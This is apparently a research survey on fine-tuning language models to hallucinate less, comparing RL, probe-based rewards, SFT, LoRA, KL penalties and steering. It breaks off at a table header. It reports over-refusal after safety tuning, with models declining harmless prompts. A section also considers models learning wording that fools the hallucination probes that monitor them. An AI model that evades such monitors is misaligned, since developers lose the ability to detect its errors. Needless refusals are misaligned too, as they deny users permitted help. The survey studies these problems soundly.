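Developers usually train reasoning models with the scheme in the first row, using only problems that have solutions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that this makes models less likely to abstain when a problem has no answer, which agrees with the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models. Training only on solvable problems does not reward a model for recognising unsolvable ones. Adding a small share of unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data restored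 much of the abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that training on factual questions should not target accuracy alone, because a truthful model also needs to recognise uncertainty.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the scheme in the second row. The researchers, from Peking University and Xiaomi, trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B on a mixture of quiz questions, mathematics problems and requests for long answers. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable ones from Song and colleagues' data. In one version, the reward for long answers depended only on the final answer. In the other, the model also summarised its reasoning, and the checker scored the summary. All figures in the table are percentages.

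| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Answer scored | Summary scored | MiMo-7B, before | Answer scored | Summary scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics, declined | 5.5 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 40.6 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| TriviaQA, right / wrong | 33.7 / 65.9 | 41.2 / 18.8 | 45.4 / 28.9 | 36.5 / 61.5 | 43.3 / 26.9 | 45.9 / 27.9 |
| SimpleQA, right / wrong | 2.7 / 70.6 | 0.7 / 5.0 | 1.8 / 13.0 | 1.9 / 51.1 | 1.9 / 12.4 | 2.2 / 14.2 |
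| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 49.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 49.2 | 52.5 |

On TriviaQA, both models gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. But the training data included other TriviaQA questions, and accuracy on SimpleQA did not improve, so the better recall may not extend far beyond the kind of question the models were trained on.

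The AIME results show that the models did not start declining every mathematics problem. MiMo improved a lot, but Qwen got worse in three of four cases. Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's losses to forgetting caused by training data of lower quality than its original data. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the losses could also be noise. AIME is a poor test for side effects anyway, because the training included ordinary mathematics problems. The study includes no tests of coding or instruction following.

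Long answers became much shorter. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and their penalty for uninformative answers wasn't enough to prevent the shortening. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer, calculated from the paper's figures, for the version that scored summaries. FACTS Grounding requires answers based on a supplied document, so its errors are intrinsic hallucinations.

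| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | MiMo-7B, before | MiMo-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, correct / wrong | 7.1 / 1.4 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 12.1 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 0.3 |
| Biographies (FActScore), correct / wrong | 4.8 / 11.8 | 6.1 / 1.9 | 3.8 / 15.9 | 3.1 / 8.2 |
| LongFact (other factual requests), correct / wrong | 20.3 / 2.3 | 14.3 / 0.4 | 19.7 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 1.4 |

For Qwen's biographies this is an excellent result, even though the trained Qwen models declined to write roughly 30% of them. But on the two tests where the models were already fairly accurate, they lost between 27% and 58% of their correct claims. Qwen's LongFact answers lost 6.0 correct claims along with 1.9 wrong ones, which makes sense only for a user who minds a wrong claim more than three times as much as they value a correct one. Rewarding the model for making as many claims as before restored some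 of the length but produced the lowest accuracy of the remedies the researchers tried.

The learned caution can also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they tested it without the instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A developer who measures hallucination with that instruction in place should not expect the same result when users run the model without it.

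### Using the model's own activity as the reward

Checking every claim against web pages is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replace most of this checking with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their method, RLFR, trains Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes:

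1. One probe finds the checkable claims in a long answer, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. If that estimate is at least 70%, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeded. This estimate becomes the reward, provided that the original Gemma model judges the text readable and specific.
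4. RL makes successful retractions and corrections more likely.

The first two probes can keep running after training. When they flag a claim, a program inserts the model's correction into the answer, and the model continues from there. In one answer, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven.

The headline 58% reduction in hallucination includes the effects of using the probes at answer time and choosing among 32 attempts at each correction. The table breaks down the reduction in percentage points.

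| System | Fewer false claims from training | Fewer false claims after inserted corrections | False claims corrected or retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained model without probes | 10.0 | – | – | 10.0 |
| Trained model with probes | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 corrections | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

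The trained weights alone give the 10% reduction. The probes alone give 31% without any RL, mainly because the model answers more carefully once it has seen corrections in its own answer. Combining training and probes adds about 16 points beyond the sum of their separate effects, because the trained model writes much better corrections. Without the choice among 32 attempts, training raised the share of correctly flagged claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted from 17% to 52%.

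The 10% is small, but the trained model didn't achieve it by saying less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Google's Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims, a drawback reported only in the appendix. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did, because the reward gives no credit for maintaining a claim. The probes raised about one false alarm per answer, so the full system retracts or wrongly "corrects" roughly one true claim in each long answer.

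Prasad and colleagues describe the trained model's scores on ten standard tests as similar to the original's. Nine changed by 1 point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, a loss of about 280 questions on the full test, which is too many to be chance. The researchers used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original, but they reset the penalty's reference to the current model after 192 of the 360 training steps. This let the model drift further and may have contributed to the drop. Their mathematics tests are also hard to interpret. The original model scored 23.3% on MATH in their setup, compared with Google's published 83.8%, so something other than mathematical ability was probably limiting the score.

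### Does training on a probe ruin it?

A probe can detect a model's hallucinations only while they are related to the model's internal activity in the same way as when the probe was trained. If training rewards the model for claims that the probe scores as true, the model's activity might change so that false claims also score as true. The developer would then lose a way of detecting hallucinations and might believe that training had removed them.

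Prasad and colleagues try to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can influence the copy's activity only through that text, and readability checks limit how strange the text can become. The reward for a correction never uses the two probes that detect false claims.

The evidence supports this reply for the amount of training tested. The monitoring probes caught about 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, while false alarms rose from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when run on the trained model's activity instead of the frozen copy's.

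A frozen copy doesn't stop a model from learning wording that fools the probe. The main evidence that this didn't happen is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking with web search, also judged many more corrections successful after training. But the probes were trained on Gemini's judgments, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with further training. A cautious developer would keep at least one probe out of training and regularly compare its output with human checks.

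### A few thousand prompts can mean millions of answers

An SFT dataset of 5,000 examples contains 5,000 finished answers, and the model may need only one pass through them. In RL, the model generates its own answers to each prompt during training. Chen and colleagues typically trained for 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 256,000 answers. If they went through the data four times, the maximum they mention, they needed only about 8,000 different prompts. Judged by the number of prompts, Binary RAR would count as a small targeted fine-tune. But the 32-billion-parameter checker also had to process up to 4,096 tokens of evidence for each answer, or up to about a billion tokens in total.

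| Method | Prompts used | Answers scored | What scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | About 8,000, if repeated four times | 256,000 | Qwen3-32B, with web pages |
| RLFR | At most 11,520 | 11.8 million short corrections | Probes and Gemma 3 12B |
| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | At least 35,840 | Fixed rules for short answers, a 120-billion-parameter model for long ones |

RLFR has the most extreme ratio, with 1,024 scored corrections for each prompt in a batch. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check the corrections in the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the rewards from their probes. The $3,800 covers only the rewards during RL. To train the probes, they first had Gemini check about 5 million claims, twice each, and grade around 660,000 retractions and corrections. The probes therefore pay off much more over a long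 training run, or several runs on the same model, than in a single small experiment.

SFT and DPO can also require many sampled answers, either to sort known facts from unknown ones or to make preference pairs. But a developer can produce those answers in advance and reuse them to try different training settings, while each new RL run has to generate and score its own. Generating new answers in each run may also be why RL tends to damage other skills less, as the next section explains.

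Shortening an RL run saves money, but the model is likely to learn mostly caution, with little gain in correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained for 140 steps on 32 A100 graphics processors. Wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy barely rose. The models began to answer many more questions correctly only after the error rate had levelled off.

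## What decides how much capability a small fine-tune costs?

A fine-tune reduces general capability when it changes how the model responds to prompts unrelated to the training. Researchers have studied this mostly by teaching models mathematics, science or tool use, and the losses can be large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), it lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. The hallucination fine-tunes in earlier sections mostly lost a point or two on such tests, so the experiments on other tasks are a better guide to which choices matter than to how much capability a hallucination fine-tune will lose.

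### Why training on one skill disturbs others

A model stores arithmetic, French and chemists' birthdays in shared weights, so a training step that improves one can damage the others. The SFT loss doesn't measure this damage, which researchers call forgetting.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, give a useful approximation. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, where a tiny change to the weights makes almost no difference. For a somewhat larger change Δ,

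increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · Δᵀ H Δ

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction therefore does about four times the damage. But direction matters too, and a large change in a flat direction can be harmless. The formula only holds for small changes, and a finished chat model has moved away from the pretraining minimum, so it is a rough picture.

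Some training tokens damage general skills more than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the damage to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training text. Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it assigned them greatly reduced the damage. Abstention training probably contains many such tokens, because it puts "I don't know" where the model would confidently have written a name, but the experiments did not cover abstention.

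### How far the model moves from the original

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, SFT had damaged the model's old skills, while RL had left them nearly unchanged.

Finding out why required hundreds of runs, so the researchers switched to a tiny image classifier. They trained it to label handwritten digits as odd or even and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can calculate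 it from the training prompts alone, without guessing which old skills are at risk.

Training on the model's own answers keeps this divergence small. Suppose the original model p answers a question correctly with probability s, spread over many different wordings. We want a new distribution q that only gives right answers. For any such q,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to right answers) − log s

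The first term is never negative, and it is zero when q is simply p with the wrong answers removed. So the smallest possible move is −log s. To get there, a developer can sample answers from the model, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest, and RL with a right-or-wrong reward does much the same at every step. If the model is right 25% of the time, the smallest move is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose SFT teaches it one particular answer written by a person, which the model would have written word for word once in a million attempts. That move is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has moved ten times as far. (Binary RAR's all-or-nothing reward relies on a similar argument.)

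The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the best predictor, KL(p ‖ q). This matters little in practice, because the proof's version still explained 93% of the forgetting in the small network.

Two further experiments suggest that the training text matters more than the algorithm. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels that required the smallest change, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. They also tried SimPO, a method related to DPO, with answers from outside the model, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Preference pairs therefore probably need to come from the model too.

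*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested how often training answers need to be resampled, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused much more forgetting than RL, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. A likely reason is that a model trained repeatedly on one sampled answer learns its exact wording, and so changes more than it needs to. Removing RL's explicit KL penalty made little difference in most tests.

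None of these experiments targeted hallucination. The closest evidence is from PKUE, where Qwen's general responses got worse when another model wrote its preference pairs.

### Learning rate and number of passes

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that SFT's bad reputation comes largely from researchers choosing learning rates only for the best score on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions, and measured nine kinds of existing skill, from coding to refusing harmful requests.

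The table below compares SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model generates its own answer, and a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model, is given the correct answer and supplies the target probabilities for each token. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on old skills, in percentage points, for two ways of choosing the settings.

| New task | Method | Best sum of gain and retention, gain / loss | Best gain only, gain / loss |
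|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

In chemistry, the last 2.2 points of SFT's gain came with a 7.1-point loss in other skills. The trade-off was even starker in tool use, where a gain 1.03 points smaller came with old-skill scores 9.27 points higher. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question.

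This weakens the case that a model has to train on its own answers, but doesn't overturn it. Careful SFT matched SDFT on two tasks and did clearly worse on the bar exam. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on that task and SDFT gained 18.5. The two explanations are compatible, because a lower learning rate probably keeps the KL divergence small. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign during training in the size of the weight changes or in the training loss, but they don't report tracking KL divergence.

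Most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a response to a harmful request. Multiple-choice scores, including MMLU, stayed comparatively stable. Many hallucination papers rely on MMLU to show that the model kept its skills, so their evaluations may miss losses like these.

A lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B to reason step by step. After one pass through the data, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. Its score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises hallucinations, rose from 54.7% to 76.0% at the higher rate but only to 59.8% at the lower one. The model may have been only partway through learning a new style of answer. That is less likely when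 a finished chat model learns to abstain, but the result is still a reason to test several rates.

A low learning rate also needs enough steps. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the same amount and does little to reduce forgetting further. Over two passes, five thousand examples give 625 steps in batches of 16 but only 78 in batches of 128. The extra steps may explain why Joshi and colleagues found that, below the rate where severe forgetting starts, models trained with smaller batches usually learned as much or more without extra forgetting.

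The number of passes seems to matter less than the learning rate, at least over a short run. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate helped only slightly more than two. At high rates, severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. But long training did great harm when Gekhman and colleagues made 50 passes over unknown facts, and their result is direct evidence about hallucination.

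### How many weights can change

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and can preserve more of a model's general capability, but the advantage varies by subject. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, an old model. After training on about 110,000 programming examples, the model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science with LoRA at rank 64, and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA at that rank also learned less, scoring 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes through the data, compared with a best score of 49.7% for full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 closed that gap and still forgot less. After training on mathematics, however, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, averaging 56.7% on the same three tests compared with 55.9%.

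Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of learning rates. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They could reproduce the 2024 result by keeping only the learning rate that was best for the new task. So LoRA's apparent protection may come largely from comparing it with full fine-tuning at too high a learning rate. However, their test on a 7B model covered only mathematics, where the 2024 experiments had also favoured full fine-tuning, and their programming tests used GPT-2, a tiny and very old model.

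Other results on LoRA are also mixed. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused substantial forgetting, and that penalizing changes that matter to old skills recovered about 4 points. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the only direct test on factual errors in this report, LoRA helped much less than self-distillation. LoRA is worth using because it saves memory and is easy to remove, but it doesn't replace a search for the right learning rate.

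A more extreme option is to leave the weights alone and train only the system message. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2024) did this with a method called SynTra. The model was given a list of random names and asked for those beginning with a certain letter, because a program can easily spot an invented name. The researchers used this task to train a string of numerical vectors appended to the system message, then tested whether the vectors also reduced intrinsic hallucination in answers based on web documents, in meeting summaries and in clinical reports. Some versions added a KL penalty that kept responses to 50,000 unrelated prompts close to the original model's.

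The table gives the percentage of responses that contained something the source text didn't support, averaged over the three tasks. Orca and Vicuna are 13B models from 2023.

| What they trained | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| All weights | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, with KL penalty | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message, with KL penalty | 18.3 | 33.4 |

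Training all of Orca's weights made it hallucinate more, even though it did well on the name task. It had probably learned quirks of that task. For example, correct lists of names never contained a line break, and training on them made models use fewer line breaks elsewhere.

For Vicuna, the KL penalty mattered much more than the number of trained parameters, and the two approaches performed about equally with it. Most of Orca's improvement came from the 207 clinical reports, where the share fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. These reports lost 19% of their unsupported medical terms and only 1% of the supported ones, so the model wasn't just writing less. SynTra shows that limiting what can change sometimes helps. But it used 100,000 training examples and checked for side effects mainly on the same three tasks, not on coding or mathematics.

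### Holding the old behaviour in place

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to add general text to the training and penalise changes in how the model responds to it:

loss on new task + λ · loss on general text

Marek and colleagues tried several versions on Llama 3.2 1B's chat model while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting on MMLU and two other tests of knowledge and common sense. Llama's original pretraining data isn't public, so they used either data from another model, Olmo 3, or text that Llama wrote when given only the marker that opens a document. A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo data made forgetting worse than adding no extra text, probably because the model had to learn the style of that data as well as Verilog.

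Mixing a public instruction dataset into a fine-tune to protect the model may therefore harm it. It's safer to have the original model write the general responses, or to use the KL penalty.

The same paper found that small models trained on enormous amounts of text had no room for new information and had to overwrite old knowledge, which no penalty can prevent. This is unlikely to matter for a small fine-tune. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model holds at least 2 billion bits. Five thousand answers of 100 tokens, at a generous 10 bits per token, contain 5 million bits.

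The penalty can also apply to the training examples. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation does this and is the best evidence that the approach reduces hallucination. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a reference that changes during training. Its method kept two 3B models' general scores close to their original levels while they learned mathematics, medical calculations or instruction following.

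Weight averaging works after training. If W₀ is the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones, the developer uses

(1 − a) · W₀ + a · W₁

for some a between 0 and 1. The approximation at the start of this section explains the appeal. At a = 0.5 the model has moved half as far, so the damage should be about a quarter. If the loss on the new task is also roughly quadratic, with its minimum at W₁, the model keeps three quarters of the improvement. Real models are less tidy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, compared averaging with LoRA, penalties on weight changes and their own method of giving tokens different weights. Their own method did best, and none of them removed the tradeoff completely. There is no test here of averaging against hallucination, but it is cheap to try. With LoRA, a developer only has to multiply the added matrix by a.

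### Steering during training

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, treats hallucination as a trait that corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Subtracting this direction while the model generates text can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the direction at one layer during fine-tuning, so that the activity h becomes h + c·v, where v is the direction and c the strength. If the training data encourages hallucination, the added vector already shifts the activity in that direction, so there is less pressure on the weights to change to produce the same shift. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

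Follow-up work by two of the same researchers recommended this method because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They deliberately trained the models on data that causes hallucination, using different steering strengths. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting, first on how strongly a judge model found the trait in the responses, then on how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded.

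| Model | Hallucination trait, strongest steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without steering, the trait scores after training on either hallucination or sycophancy data were between 89% and 100%, so steering only partly prevented hallucination. Steering had a much larger effect on refusals, which it was not meant to change. In this case the side effect was welcome, since the training data had apparently weakened refusals, but it did not show up in MMLU scores. Each result comes from a single run.

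The experiment tests only whether steering can stop bad data from causing hallucination, while developers usually want to know whether it can make an ordinary model hallucinate less. Steering might help a company that has to train on a specialised dataset full of unfamiliar facts.

### A recipe

A developer with a few thousand examples could proceed as follows.

1. **Let the model write the training answers.** Keep its correct answers to questions it knows. For questions it doesn't know, instruct it to admit ignorance, save the wording it uses, and train on that without the instruction. For more than one pass, sample again before each. The evidence from *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* is borrowed from other tasks, while PKUE supports using the model's own pairs for factual questions. The suggestion about the wording of abstentions is an inference from these results.
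2. **Start with two passes, a small batch and a middling learning rate.** If old skills fall by more than 2 points, try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. Then try a larger batch once. Joshi and colleagues found that this procedure needed 4 runs instead of 21. It picked the best settings on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of them on the third. For LoRA, the range should be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. This step is borrowed too.
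3. **Judge each run on hallucination and old skills together.** Use a score that penalises wrong answers, not a count of abstentions. For old skills, MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests were enough to pick the same settings as all nine of Joshi and colleagues' categories. Abstention training also needs a set of easy factual questions, to catch over-refusal.
4. **Track KL divergence from the original model.** Have the original answer a few hundred of the training prompts, and average log(p₀/p) over its answers, where p₀ and p are the probabilities under the original and the fine-tuned model. There is no known safe value, but of two runs that reduce hallucination equally, the one with the lower divergence is the better bet.
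5. **If skills still fall, add a KL penalty.** Apply it to the training examples, to general text written by the original model, or to both. This step has the best direct support, from self-distillation and SynTra, though neither experiment tested a wide range of skills.
6. **Try averaging the result with the original weights** at a few values of a. The evidence is borrowed and thin, but it takes no further training.
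7. **Run the full set of capability checks once,** on the chosen model and on questions that played no part in choosing it.

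## What do small fine-tunes aimed at other behaviours show?

Much of the evidence behind the recipe comes from experiments that taught models new skills, such as chemistry or tool use. Training a model to refuse harmful requests or stop repeating propaganda is closer to hallucination training, because it mostly changes how the model responds to questions it can already understand. In several such projects, a modest amount of data changed the target behaviour a lot and barely changed standard benchmark scores, but side effects appeared on other tests.

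### Refusing harmful requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, all long out of date. A typical safety example pairs a request for a guide to breaking into a house with a polite refusal.

After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. General scores stayed about the same. With 2,000 safety examples, the model scored 0.1 points lower on the reading test BoolQ and 0.3 points lower on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 30.2% to 33.0%. These changes are relative to the model trained on ordinary instructions alone,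 so they don't measure what a finished chat model would lose.

The main side effect was needless caution, which none of those benchmarks could detect. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

Refusal, like abstention, requires a model to decline some prompts and answer others. Refusal should be easier to teach, because a request for a burglary guide is harmful whichever model receives it, whereas the right response to a question about a chemist's birthplace depends on what the model knows. Yet the model still learned to react to alarming words. An abstention fine-tune could go wrong in the same way by teaching a model to react to unusual names.

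Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed harmful instructions more often than models whose examples phrased the same requests as instructions. Even the model without safety examples tended to reject hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but would write arguments for them when told to. A model might also learn to admit ignorance when asked a direct question but still invent facts when told to write a biography. Developers should therefore include both questions and instructions in the training data and the tests.

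### Scale AI's training of Nemotron

Scale AI reported newer results in December 2026, after training NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 models to handle several risks. Its profiling test, described earlier, pairs requests to sort people by guessed traits with lawful versions of the same tasks. The 74-billion-parameter Bolt model declined 8% of the profiling requests on the first try before training and 59% after RL. It completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after. In tenant screening and enforcement, which were not in the training data, it declined 54%. The training took 27 GPU-hours, or about $186 of computing.

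This is a very selective change for such a small fine-tune, although the model still complied with two in five profiling requests. Instruction-following scores stayed within the margin of error. Despite near-perfect results on the lawful twins, the model refused slightly more harmless requests on one over-refusal benchmark and left slightly more questions unanswered on a bias benchmark. Like other harmful requests, profiling is a limited comparison for hallucination because the prompt contains the information the model needs to decide whether to refuse.

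Training the smaller Lightning model to resist dangerous requests had a clearer downside. With the model's step-by-step thinking turned on, SFT alone lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 20.8, about half of the total improvement, without adding refusals. Later stages, which included DPO, lowered the score to 15.3 but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond did not drop, but that test is too small to rule out a loss of several points.

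Turning on thinking lowered the risk score more than the training did. The untrained model scored 56.4 with thinking off and 25.8 with it on, while training with thinking off lowered the score to 38.1.

Scale AI's test of missing facts is the closest to hallucination. It measures whether a model points out that it lacks a fact it needs or guesses. Lightning pointed out the missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% of the time with thinking off. Scale AI's companion post, *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), describes the difference as a gap that more training would aim to close. Because the figures compare two settings, not the model before and after training, they are not evidence that a small fine-tune reduces such errors. They do suggest that a developer should try turning on thinking first, though this may not help every model, since Kirichenko and colleagues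 found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention on average.

Scale AI sells this kind of post-training and designed both the profiling test and FORTRESS, so the results would be more convincing if an independent group repeated them.

### Replacing propaganda with facts

Some models repeat a government's false account of events. This is closer to hallucination than a failure to refuse is, because the model confidently states something untrue. But the cause is different, because the model may have learned the facts and still give the official version, whereas a model that invents a birthday never learned the right one.

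Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B often deflected politically sensitive questions or answered them with the Chinese government's account. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes an attempt to change this. Nous Research, a company that develops open models, used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with answers written by another open model, Inkling. Razzaq's *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the training set had 29,236 answers and that two passes through it came to about 52.8 million tokens. That is about three times the upper limit for a small targeted fine-tune.

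The company tested the resulting model, Arete-27B, on 803 prompts of its own, each with two to four required facts from a source article. A judge model checked whether each answer stated or contradicted those facts and whether it adopted the official line. The table gives results for Qwen and Arete with thinking off.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B | Inkling (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that adopt the official line | 22% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
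| Fact score, from 0 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.98 | 3.96 |

Arete closed 97% of the gap to its teacher on adopting the official line, but only about 40% of the gap on facts. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning changes behaviour more easily than it adds knowledge. The 40% probably overstates how much the model learned. An answer scores zero if it contradicts a single required fact or evasively states none, so the model could raise its score a lot by stating facts it already knew. After training, 216 of the 803 answers still scored zero, down from 359.

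The evidence also covers only English. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR points out in its summary *Arete-27B* (2026) that all the training and test prompts were in English and that Nous Research published no results for questions in Chinese.

Razzaq reports two results for general capability. Arete scored 65.60% on Hermes Bench, where Qwen scored 65.77%, and 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Qwen scored 67%. Nous Research considers the first difference noise and doesn't claim credit for the second. Terminal-Bench is a useful check because it tests models on command-line tasks, a kind of work that hallucination papers rarely test. But neither score shows whether Arete now hallucinates more on other subjects. It could, because another model wrote the training answers, which may contain many facts that Qwen didn't know.

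### Traits that come with the training answers

A teacher model can also pass on unintended habits. Google DeepMind's 2026 research update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on SFT. The researchers gave Gemini's usual SFT to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished models. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe responses, over-refusal and cheating at programming tasks, so RL seems to have added little to these traits. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families.

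A June 2026 follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the source of particular traits. One was date confusion, in which Gemini 3 Flash sometimes responded as if the year might not be 2026, even when summarising a document from 2026. This is close to intrinsic hallucination because the response conflicts with the text the model was given.

The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The trained model was confused about the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The researchers then varied the answers to the 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, separately from the rest.

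| The 734 prompts that involve dates | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
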